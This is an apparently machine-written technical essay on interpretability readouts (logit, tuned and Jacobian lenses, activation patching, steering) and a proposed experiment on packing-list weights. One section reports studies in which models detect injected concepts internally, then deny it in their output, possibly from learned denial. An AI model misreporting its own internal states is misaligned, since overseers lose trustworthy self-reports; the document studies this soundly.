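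A tuned lens can make the opposite error and show an answer before the model has computed it. Its maps are trained to predict the model's final output, so they will use any linear clue to that output, including clues the model does not use. Suppose packing lists headed "industrial" usually total over 50 kilograms, and a fine-tuned model adds up the weights without using the heading. A tuned lens fitted to these lists could learn to associate "industrial" with "2" and show the right answer before the model has added anything. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On prompts that required unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output and miss those steps. They found it less useful than the plain logit lens for studying internal computation.

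Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same information as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the vector's component along it with that component's average. They then removed the same directions from the model's own vectors. The effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model.

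In another test, on Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the vector's components along them with those from a different text. The lens's predictions and the model's output then shifted in similar ways. The shifts agreed more closely at later layers, and somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These tests make it unlikely that a tuned lens fitted to general text depends much on features that the model doesn't use, but they don't show that the model has computed its answer by the layer where the lens displays it. If a vector contains the two numbers in a sum, removing them will hurt both the model and a lens that predicts the sum from them. A test set in which headings and weights disagree would be a good check for the packing lists. If the lens shows "2" in the early layers for light industrial lists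 that the model eventually gets right, its early readout is based on the heading.

After fine-tuning, researchers can fit a new lens or reuse the one fitted to the base model. Belrose and colleagues reused the base model's maps for Vicuna, combining them with Vicuna's own unembedding. This transferred lens did much better than the logit lens and nearly as well as a new one. However, *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, a page of Oliver's Notes, cautions that a fitted map can hide a change of coordinates, so a lens refitted after fine-tuning could hide a change that the training caused. A transferred lens avoids this problem because its maps stay fixed. But Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the directions that represent a feature, in which case a transferred lens may fail to show an answer that is still present.

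Using both lenses helps to distinguish a change in how the model encodes its answer from a change in the layer where the answer forms. If the emergence layer moves under the transferred lens but not under the refitted one, fine-tuning has probably changed only the encoding.

### The Jacobian lens

The main proposal of Gurnee and colleagues is a lens that corrects for changes of coordinates without learning to predict the output. If someone nudges one coordinate of the vector at layer ℓ, the later layers pass the change on, and the final vector shifts. The Jacobian matrix lists these shifts for every pair of coordinates, in the limit of very small nudges. Gurnee and colleagues average it over a thousand prompts of general text, over the positions t in each prompt where the nudge happens, and over the positions t′ where its effect shows, which include t and all later ones:

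J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

z_ℓ = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, so a small change at layer ℓ reaches the final layer unchanged. In the example with directions a and w, the later layers add two units along w for each unit along a. J_ℓ includes this effect, so the Jacobian lens reads 1.5 × 2 = 3 at layer 15, ten layers before the logit lens does. A direction that only correlates with the answer adds nothing to the Jacobian lens reading, because a small change along it doesn't affect the output.

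In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At a token in the middle of the copied text, the readout went from "arithmetic" in early layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, it switched to the next piece of the word the model was copying. Gurnee and colleagues also checked that what the readout shows affects the model's output. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the component for its choice with that for a different item. In 88 per cent of trials, the new item entered the model's top five outputs.

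The Jacobian and logit lenses agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens recovers content that the logit lens misses, but its readings in roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise.

A readout averaged over general text can also point to the wrong layer. The average barely reflects something the model does only with packing lists. Effects that differ between prompts can also cancel. If "1" means "over" in half of the prompts and "under" in the other half, a nudge towards "heavy" raises "1" as often as it lowers it, and the average is zero. The average also includes later positions, so a label may rank high because the model is likely to use it further on. Gurnee and colleagues tried a variant restricted to the present position and got qualitatively similar results, but they weren't trying to identify the single layer at which an answer appears.

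Even a perfect reading of tokens would leave much of the vector unexamined. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part that a few of the lens's token directions could express and a remainder. The first part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, so a graded estimate of weight could easily be in the remainder.

For a fine-tuned model, researchers could compute J_ℓ separately on general text and on task prompts, with one matrix for each assignment of labels. If the emergence layer changes substantially between these matrices, it depends on the choice of prompts as well as the state of the model.

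### Margins that shrink while the answer stays

Every lens discussed here ends with the model's final normalisation, which divides the vector by a measure of its length. In this invented example, the reading is simply the component along the answer direction divided by the length:

| Layer | Answer component | Vector length | Reading | Reading with length fixed at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
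| 21 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 22 | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The reading halves at layer 21, which adds only material unrelated to the answer, and falls again at layer 22, even though that layer strengthens the answer. Someone reading the fourth column would wrongly conclude that the model was losing its answer.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of whether open models can stand in for closed ones, separate the two influences. Let h be the old vector, h′ the new one, v the answer direction and f the quantity that the normalisation divides by. The change in the reading is then

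v·(h′ − h) / f(h) + v·h′ · (1/f(h′) − 1/f(h))

The first term is the direct effect of what the layer added, and the second is the effect of the new length. The two terms are 0 and −0.3 from layer 20 to 21, and +0.2 and −0.25 from layer 21 to 22.

Chlenski and colleagues found the length effect to be small in practice. But they compared final-layer vectors for the same prompt with and without one of its sentences, and removing a sentence should change the vector's length much less than passing through ten layers does. The outlier coordinates that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia could make the effect larger. If two coordinates account for most of the vector's length, any layer that changes them rescales every answer logit.

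Whether this moves the emergence layer depends on the criterion and the model. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 use RMSNorm, which multiplies all logits by the same positive factor. That can't change which answer leads, so it affects only criteria that require a minimum margin. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also adds a fixed offset after dividing. If that offset contributes −0.4 to the margin, the readings at layers 20 and 21 become +0.2 and −0.1, and the leading answer changes because the vector grew.

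The last column of the table gives the check. Researchers can divide the vectors from all layers by the length of the final layer's vector. The reading is then a running total of what each layer has added along the answer direction. If a margin falls in the ordinary readout but not in this one, the model has only added to the vector in other directions.

### A preference for one label

The logit lens is biased toward some tokens regardless of the input. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, for both the lens and the model's final output, and comparing the averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. The same measure gives 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different ability.

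Consider a model that gathers evidence about packing lists steadily from layer 11 on, adding 0.5 to the margin of the correct answer at each layer, while the lens gives "1" a constant advantage of 2. For light lists, whose answer is "1", the correct answer leads from the first layer. For heavy lists, the margin is

m_ℓ = −2 + 0.5 (ℓ − 10)

which is 0 at layer 14 and positive from layer 15. The model treats both kinds of list identically, yet their emergence layers are 1 and 15. Their average, 8, is a layer at which the model has no evidence at all.

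Calculating the emergence layer separately for each correct label reveals the problem. On a balanced test set, one can also subtract the average of z("2") − z("1") at each layer, which here gives layer 11 for both kinds of list.

The subtraction means something different if the preference is the model's own. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tested models on counting how often a letter occurs in a word, with the correct answers evenly spread over 1, 2 and 3. Qwen2.5-3B answered "1" almost every time. A corrected readout of such a model might show which count it has some evidence for, but not which answer it will give.

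### Several spellings and several tokens

Most vocabularies contain a word like "yes" several times, with and without a capital or a leading space. Fine-tuning trains one of these spellings at the output, but middle layers may favour others. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, therefore added up the probabilities of several forms of "yes", including the Chinese 是, when they applied the logit lens to a Chinese-made model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. On logits, the equivalent sum over a set S of spellings is

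z(S) = log Σ_{v∈S} exp(z(v))

If three forms of "yes" each have a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 2.5, each form of "yes" is 0.5 below "no", but their combined logit (the log of their summed exponentials) is 3.1, which is higher. The sum has to include the same number of forms for each answer. If "no" also has three forms at 2.5, its combined logit is 3.6, again higher than that of "yes". When all the logits are equal, counting five forms of one answer and one of the other would give the first an advantage of log 5, about 1.6.

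The readout can also point to the wrong layer when answers have more than one token. If the options are "New York", "New Delhi" and "Paris", the token "New" may lead at the first answer position before the model has chosen between New York and New Delhi. The emergence layer of "New" then marks only a partial choice. The Jacobian lens in its basic form has the same limitation because it assigns one direction to each token.

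Researchers can test whether spelling matters by replacing the labels with single tokens that don't share a beginning and rerunning the same questions, as the study of the hard decision layer did with Arabic numerals. If they can't change the labels, they can compare the emergence layer for one spelling with the emergence layer for the sum of all spellings to see how much the choice of spelling contributes.

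### Answers that appear and then fade

Sometimes the correct answer seems to be present in late layers but is gone from the output, so whether it has an emergence layer depends on the rule used to define one.

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, most models counted letters hardly better than chance, which was 33 per cent. Linear probes still recovered the count from the vector at the word's last token, with over 80 per cent accuracy at most layers. Probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model answers, in the one model for which the paper compares positions. The paper argues that late layers then suppress the correct count. It measures this as the probability of the model's answer minus the probability of the correct one, a gap that grew mainly in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP added about 4 percentage points to the gap, the last layer's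 attention 9 and its MLP 8. In LLaMA3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points, nearly all of the effect.

Much of that rise could occur without suppression. The readout covers about a hundred prompts per model, all of which the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive at the last layer. Suppose a middle layer gives "1", "2" and "3" a probability of 0.01 each and spreads the rest over unrelated words, and the output gives 0.5 to "1" and 0.25 each to "2" and "3". If "2" is correct, the gap between "1" and "2" has grown from 0 to 0.25, even though the probability of "2" has risen 25-fold. Plotting the correct token's own logit, both for prompts the model got right and for those it got wrong, would show whether it really declines.

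The paper's patching result is better evidence. The researchers copied the activation of one attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B from a prompt with a given count into a prompt with a different count. The model should then have favoured the first prompt's count more, but it favoured that count less, which widened the gap between the two prompts by about 10 to 15 per cent.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided the selection problem by comparing the same prompts with and without an injection. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen model while it processed the first turn of a conversation, stopped the injection, and then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With a plain prompt, the injection raised the final probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. In the logit lens, the two conditions began to differ at about layer 48. The difference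 peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100 per cent before dropping steeply in the last two or three layers. Two larger models also showed a late drop.

A general push towards "yes" doesn't seem to explain the final answers. Answers to questions with an obvious answer shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. However, answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points in some conditions. These figures describe only the output, so they don't rule out a false "yes" at layer 60. Applying the lens to the control questions at that layer would test for this.

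Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from human feedback or its original training text to deny unusual abilities, or may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. They did not test these explanations. They cite work by Macar and colleagues that supports the learned-denial explanation in another model, Gemma3-27B. Removing directions associated with refusal raised that model's detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

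Denial probably doesn't fully explain why the signal faded, because it also faded in a second task, where the model had to answer with a number to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. The readout's information about the right concept peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then fell. This fits what Gurnee and colleagues observed in Claude, where the last few layers replace whatever the model was representing with the next token. It also fits a change of coordinates, which Belrose and colleagues often found to be sharpest at the last layer.

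The last layers may also subtract a fixed amount from "yes" on every prompt. If so, the readout at layer 60 overstates "yes" whatever the question, and the drop is a routine correction. Researchers can test this by adding up what the last three layers contribute along the direction from "no" to "yes", dividing each contribution by the same final length. They would then compare the totals for prompts with an injection, the same prompts without one, and unrelated yes-or-no questions. Equal totals would mean a routine correction, while a clearly more negative total after injections would show that these layers suppress the detection signal itself.

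## Which experiments can show how the answer is computed?

Even a well-chosen readout only shows what a researcher can decode from a vector. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the vector and check whether the answer changes.

### Decodable and used

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches between what probes could recover and what affected the answer in vision transformers that count objects. At the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the vectors at the objects' positions, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at these positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. Replacement probably had no effect at the last layer because hardly any attention remains there to carry information from the objects to the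 position where the model answers.

A probe can also succeed at every layer while an intervention works mainly at one. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes on the full vectors of Chameleon-7B, a text-and-image model, could distinguish its tasks at every layer, but intervening at a single layer had its largest effect at layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, probes did better at some layers than others, but intervening along a single direction had no effect.

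*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe into features, directions that are each active on only a few inputs, and removed some of them from the model. The features that best matched the probe's weights were often not the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Removing features chosen for both their match to the weights and how active they were flipped the behaviour 17.6 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as removing features chosen for their match alone.

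### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching, which several of the earlier experiments used, can also measure partial effects. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, discuss the choice of measure and its pitfalls. For the packing lists, researchers could run the model on a 70-kilogram list, save the vector at the last position after layer 15, and insert it at the same place while the model reads a 30-kilogram list. Let D be the logit of "2" minus the logit of "1". The share of the difference that the patch transfers is

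effect = (D_patched − D_30) / (D_70 − D_30)

If D is −4 for the light list, +4 for the heavy one and −0.5 after patching, the effect is 44 per cent. A researcher who counted only changed answers would record no effect, because "1" still leads. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the metric or the altered input could lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

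Patching a whole vector transfers everything in it, including the category, the weight and any trace of the wording. To test one property, researchers can restrict the patch to a few directions, a method that *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls subspace activation patching. For a single direction v of length 1, it is

h ← h + ((h_donor − h)·v) v

Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the model still answers correctly, it may nevertheless use that component when others are unavailable, because another component can do the same job. A wrong answer may occur because the ablation produced a vector unlike any the model normally encounters.

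Steering, like injection, adds a chosen amount of a candidate direction. A steering experiment needs to test several strengths and compare the results with those from random directions. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) steered a small vision-language model along directions from a counting probe. Accuracy rose on all four datasets within a range of strengths, but very strong steering ruined the answers, and random directions only made the answers worse. Cacioli used four strengths and ten random directions for the same reason.

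Researchers should also check what steering does to answers that were already right. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) identified a direction that separates plus from minus signs in models doing mathematics. Removing it at the layers that write the sign changed the sign, while removing it at control layers did not. A further test removed the direction from both sign-writing layers at once and measured the effect separately on wrong minuses, wrong pluses, correct minuses and correct pluses. An intervention that turned every minus into a plus would fix the wrong minuses but spoil the correct ones.

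### How far a list has to move before its answer flips

Suppose a layer represents the weight along v as g·x, where x is again the weight minus 50 kilograms. Pushing the vector back by α lowers the represented weight by α/g kilograms, so a list over the limit flips once α exceeds g·x. Now suppose the layer holds only a category, as +c for "over" and −c for "under". Every list over the limit then flips at the same push, c. With g = 0.1 and c = 2, these are the pushes needed:

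| List | Graded estimate | Category state |
|---|---|---|
| 51 kg | 0.1 | 2 |
| 60 kg | 1 | 2 |
| 90 kg | 4 | 2 |

Comparisons between lists are a further check. Switching the category state of an 80-kilogram list should change its answer from "2" to "1", but its comparison with a 60-kilogram list should still show it as heavier. Lowering a graded weight by 30 kilograms should change both results.

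In the mixed case, the effect of a small push along the weight direction depends on the layer. In layers before the model applies the threshold, the push flips the answer only for lists near 50 kilograms. In later layers, it flips no answers, even if a probe can still decode the weight. The layer where the flips stop is a causal estimate of where the model makes the decision.

A proportional response isn't always evidence of a graded estimate. Near the output, adding α along the direction that separates "2" from "1" changes the margin in proportion to α in every model, because the last step is almost linear. The direction should therefore come from lists in the same category, such as lists of 60 and 80 kilograms, so that it doesn't encode a difference in the answer. It should also be added before the layers that turn the estimate into an answer.

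*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) applies this kind of test to numeric answers. It finds directions in the model's activations that track a numeric property, then shifts the activations along them to test whether the number in the model's answer steadily rises or falls accordingly.

Addition is a natural case of a graded estimate with thresholds. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define the carry potential at a digit as the total passed on from the columns to its right, before rounding down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The potential changed smoothly across the model's last-layer vectors, while the vectors as a whole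 clustered by output digit. Mistakes were concentrated between the clusters.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the potential with some Gaussian noise and then rounds down. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, a potential of 0.95 would wrongly produce a carry 31 per cent of the time, a potential of 0.8 would do so 2 per cent of the time, and one of 0.5 almost never. Steering along the carry direction should then flip sums at 0.95 with a smaller push than sums at 0.5.

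### Evidence and gates in the detection of injections

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the source of the earlier result on refusal directions in Gemma3-27B, is the fullest circuit study of reports about injections. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of this 62-layer model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The model reported 38 per cent of the injections on average and gave no false alarms.

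They first looked for the layers responsible for detection. Replacing the output of the layer-45 MLP with its average from runs without an injection lowered detection from 39.0 to 24.2 per cent, the largest drop for any component. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they patched its output from an injected run into a clean one. Removing a single attention layer made little difference, unlike freezing several attention layers together in the detection-trained Gemma 2 9B.

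To look inside the MLPs, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of many features. They could then change one feature at a time:

change in MLP output = (T − F)·d

Here F is the feature's current activity, T is the activity the researchers want, and d is the direction that the feature writes. They used this formula in injected runs to reset features to their values without an injection, and in clean runs to set features to their values from an injected run.

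Some features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, push the model towards "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and an injection suppresses them. Resetting the gates turns them back on, although the researchers call this "ablation". Other features, the evidence carriers, become more active as the injection gets stronger, and they suppress the gates. They are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection.

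| Features | Number changed | Detection after resetting them in injected runs | Detection after patching them into clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Up to 200 | 39.5% → 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
| Evidence carriers | 441,000 | 38.6% → 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| Features that favour "Yes" | Up to 200 | Little change | Near zero |

A few gates therefore have a large effect, while the evidence is spread over a huge number of features, each contributing very little. The last row shows how readouts can mislead. The researchers chose these features because they raised the logit of "Yes" over "No" more than any others. A method that traces the answer logits directly back to features would rank them among the most important, yet changing them had almost no effect on detection.

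The carriers' activity scales with injection strength, partly because the researchers used this as one of their selection criteria. The carriers' effect on the gates is better evidence. At injection strength 4, resetting all the carriers of the top gate roughly doubled its activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 in six example concepts. The researchers picked these carriers because they suppress the gate, so the size of the change is more informative than its direction. Resetting features with weak links to the gate changed little.

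Gates also respond gradually. The top gate's activity falls as an injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the concept vector, so plotting activity against strength gives an inverted V. The researchers selected gates for their push towards "No", not for this shape, so the selection didn't produce the inverted V.

This looks like a graded signal feeding a soft threshold. The activity of the layer-45 gates changes gradually on both sides of zero, whereas a firm decision should produce only two values. The signal also doesn't lie on a single axis. For 23 per cent of pairs of well-detected concepts, the model detected both A minus B and B minus A, which point in opposite directions. With one linear axis and one cutoff, at most one of the two could trigger a report.

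The researchers found a smooth S-shaped detection curve when they moved from the average vector of poorly detected concepts towards that of well-detected ones:

v = μ_poor + α(μ_well − μ_poor)

Detection reached 50 per cent at α ≈ 1.15. Here α is a position along the line through two averages, not an injection strength, and discrete detection could produce the same curve. At α = 1, v is the average of the well-detected concepts. The model reported this average less than half the time but reported the individual concepts 66 per cent of the time, probably because averaging removes much of what is specific to each concept.

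A subspace patching experiment supports this explanation. For well-detected concepts, replacing only the component along the axis between the two averages lowered detection from 66.1 to 39.0 per cent. Keeping that component and replacing everything else lowered it to 44.4 per cent. A researcher who steered only along the axis would find a real effect but miss about half of what detection depends on.

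The researchers didn't ask the model how strong an injection was, so the study doesn't show whether information about strength is preserved beyond the gates. Some information about the concept does bypass them. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a "yes" answer and let the model name the concept, it was right 57.7 per cent of the time, and still right 46.2 per cent of the time after they reset the gates. Asking the model in the same way which of two injections was stronger would test whether information about strength also bypasses the gates.

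Training seems to create much of this circuit. In the base model, 42.3 per cent of clean runs produced a report of an injection, about the same share as injected runs, and the gates showed a much weaker inverted V. The method could explain part of that difference, because the researchers applied transcoders trained on the instruction-tuned model to the base model. But changing whole MLP outputs, which doesn't involve transcoders, also revealed no important layer in the base model.

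The same paper contains one of the better comparisons of training objectives. The researchers trained LoRA adapters from one checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B, using the same 5,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. With direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, the detection rate exceeded the false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. With cross-entropy on the preferred responses alone, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false-alarm rate, close to the 11.5-point shortfall at the starting checkpoint. When preferred and rejected responses were randomly swapped, the difference was only 0.6 points. The objective clearly affected whether the model could discriminate, but the paper doesn't compare these versions layer by layer. The training information also differed, since only direct preference optimisation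 used the rejected responses.

### When the logit lens predicts the best steering layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that readouts can be quite useful for choosing where to intervene, which suggests that they reflect more than formatting. He gave models simple prompts with single-token answers, such as "2 + 5 =", and used the logit lens to measure how often the correct answer ranked first in the whole vocabulary at each layer. To steer towards an answer, he took the average vector for prompts with that answer, subtracted the average for the other prompts, and added the difference at one layer. He then measured the change in the answer's probability.

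Steering tended to have a larger effect at layers with higher lens accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.63 and 0.92 depending on the task and model. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Each value is the effect of steering at the chosen layer as a share of the best effect at any layer.

| Task | Layer with best logit-lens accuracy | Layer with best tuned-lens accuracy | Always the second-to-last layer |
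|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 100% | 8% | 100% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% | 92% |
| Sequence | 100% | 47% | 100% |
| Word transformation | 99.7% | 88% | 99.6% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% | 79% |

The logit lens failed on geography because it pointed to the last layer, where Gemma behaves unusually. Excluding that layer raised the figure to 100 per cent. A trained linear probe was a poor guide to where steering works, because its accuracy was over 93 per cent at every layer even though steering in the early layers had no effect.

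The last column, calculated from Billa's appendix, makes the lens's success less impressive. Always steering at the second-to-last layer did as well on three of the tasks and not much worse on the others. Both lens accuracy and the effect of steering increase with depth, so some correlation is inevitable. After controlling for depth, the pooled correlation was 0.51. The correlation for geography alone was 0.37, which could be due to chance. The steering directions for two tasks are also unreliable, because they come from only three and four prompts with the target answer.

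Steering tends to have a larger effect on concept pairs for which the lens is more accurate. Across 23 or 24 pairs such as "Europe" and "Asia", the rank correlation between peak lens accuracy and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Many pairs had almost no lens accuracy and almost no steering effect, which raises the correlation. Among pairs with lens accuracy above 10 per cent, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed above 0.8 in the other three models. "Even" and "odd" were an exception, with lens accuracy reaching 27 per cent but steering having almost no effect because the steering vector hardly pointed towards the answer token.

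The more basic limit is that the lens and the steering use the same output step. Steering adds a vector that the unembedding eventually converts to logits, and the lens measures how well the unembedding decodes the vectors already there. Near the output, the two measurements almost have to agree. Billa gives this as the reason the plain lens predicts steering better than the tuned lens, which uses a learned transformation that the added vector doesn't pass through. The result is good evidence that the lens shows where steering towards a token will work, but much weaker evidence that it shows where the model chooses the token.

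Steering can also fail at a layer the model relies on. On the sequence task, a nonlinear probe found the right answer for 91 per cent of prompts at layer 5, but steering at layer 13 had no effect. The difference of averages used for steering may be the wrong direction at that depth. Wiegreffe and colleagues found by patching Olmo 7B that an answer can be causally important before the lens shows it.

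### A proposed experiment

The following design is a proposal that combines these methods. It would use one base model and fine-tune copies of it on the same packing lists, with total weights spread evenly from 10 to 90 kilograms. Each prompt would contain only the list and the word "Answer:", so that the text is identical for every objective. The main copies would have three objectives:

| Objective | Output | Loss |
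|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: over 50 kg? | "1" or "2" | Cross-entropy |
| Many-way: which of eight 10-kg bands? | "A" to "H", assigned to bands in scrambled order | Cross-entropy |
| Numeric: total weight | Logit of one special token, with a fixed scale and a learned constant | Squared error |

These objectives differ in both target and loss. Training two more copies of the model would separate their effects. One would be trained with squared error on targets of 0 for "under" and 1 for "over", and the other with cross-entropy on the weight in whole kilograms. Llama 3 would suit the whole-kilogram copy because 25 of the 26 numbers in Cacioli's experiments were single tokens in that model. All copies would use the same LoRA settings and keep the unembedding fixed.

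Each objective needs training runs with several seeds, which determine the starting values of the LoRA weights and the order of the examples. If two objectives do not really differ in emergence layer, the chance that all five seeds of either one come out later than all five of the other is 2 in 252. With three seeds each it is 2 in 20, too high to rule out luck. Five seeds for each of the five objectives would require 25 fine-tuned models. Researchers should compare checkpoints that are equally accurate at sorting lists into over and under 50 kilograms, because longer training also enlarges margins.

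The first measurement would be the signed margin for single lists, plotted against weight at every layer as described earlier. For the many-way copies, the margin would be the combined logit of the four heavier bands minus that of the four lighter ones. For the numeric copies, it would be the predicted weight minus 50.

Linear probes would then be trained on both the fine-tuned and base models to predict weight, using only lists over the limit, with some weights held out for testing and shuffled weights as a control. Because a linear probe could add up the items' weights even if the model doesn't, its main use here would be to supply a direction for the 5-kilogram shift suggested earlier.

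Researchers could test transfer between tasks by moving the limit from 50 to 60 kilograms and counting how many new examples each yes/no copy needs to learn the new limit. A copy that estimates weight only has to shift a threshold, whereas one that picks the category from cues tied to the old limit has to learn new cues. These copies would be compared with the base model trained directly on the 60-kilogram limit. Researchers should also test whether a copy can name the heavier of two lists, but they should train separate copies for this, because mixing such questions into the main training would reward every model for keeping the weight.

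The most direct comparison would be cross-model patching, in which researchers take the last-position vector from a yes/no copy that has read a 90-kilogram list and insert it at the same layer in a numeric copy reading a 30-kilogram list. If the vector still contains a usable weight, the numeric copy should answer about 90. If it contains only "over", vectors from lists of 55, 70 and 90 kilograms should all produce the same number.

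Such a patch could also fail because fine-tuning has made the two copies represent the weight along different directions. Patching between numeric copies with different seeds would show how often this happens. Later layers can still read the 30-kilogram list through attention, so patching within a single numeric copy would show at which layers the last position determines the answer.

For the yes/no copies, the hypotheses predict these results:

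| Test | Discrete decision | Graded estimate | Graded estimate feeding a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins of single lists | Two flat bands once the answer appears | Sloping band up to the last layer | Sloping band, then two flat bands |
| Probe for weight within a category | Near the control, unless an unused weight remains | Accurate up to the last layer | Accurate before the threshold, possibly after it |
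| Lowering the represented weight by 5 kg | No flips | Flips lists up to 5 kg over the limit | The same flips before the threshold, none after it |
| Learning a 60-kg limit | About as many examples as the base model | Far fewer | Fewer, if training can adjust the threshold |
| Patching 55, 70 and 90 kg into a numeric copy | One number for all three | About 55, 70 and 90 | About 55, 70 and 90 before the threshold, one number after it |

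Margins and probes are the least reliable of these tests because they don't change anything in the model. If they suggest a graded estimate but steering doesn't flip the answer for any list near the limit at any layer, the weight estimate is probably left over from pretraining. If steering flips answers for lists near 50 kilograms even though the margins form flat bands at every layer, the model has an internal threshold and the lens doesn't detect the estimate that precedes it.

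Researchers could also use the 25 models to test the emergence layer by comparing it, in each model, with the first layer at which patching in the last-position vector from another list transfers that list's answer. If the two layers shift together across objectives and seeds, the emergence layer is a reasonable substitute for this causal measurement. If the objective shifts only the emergence layer, training has changed the layer at which the answer becomes readable but not the layer at which the last-position vector begins to determine it.
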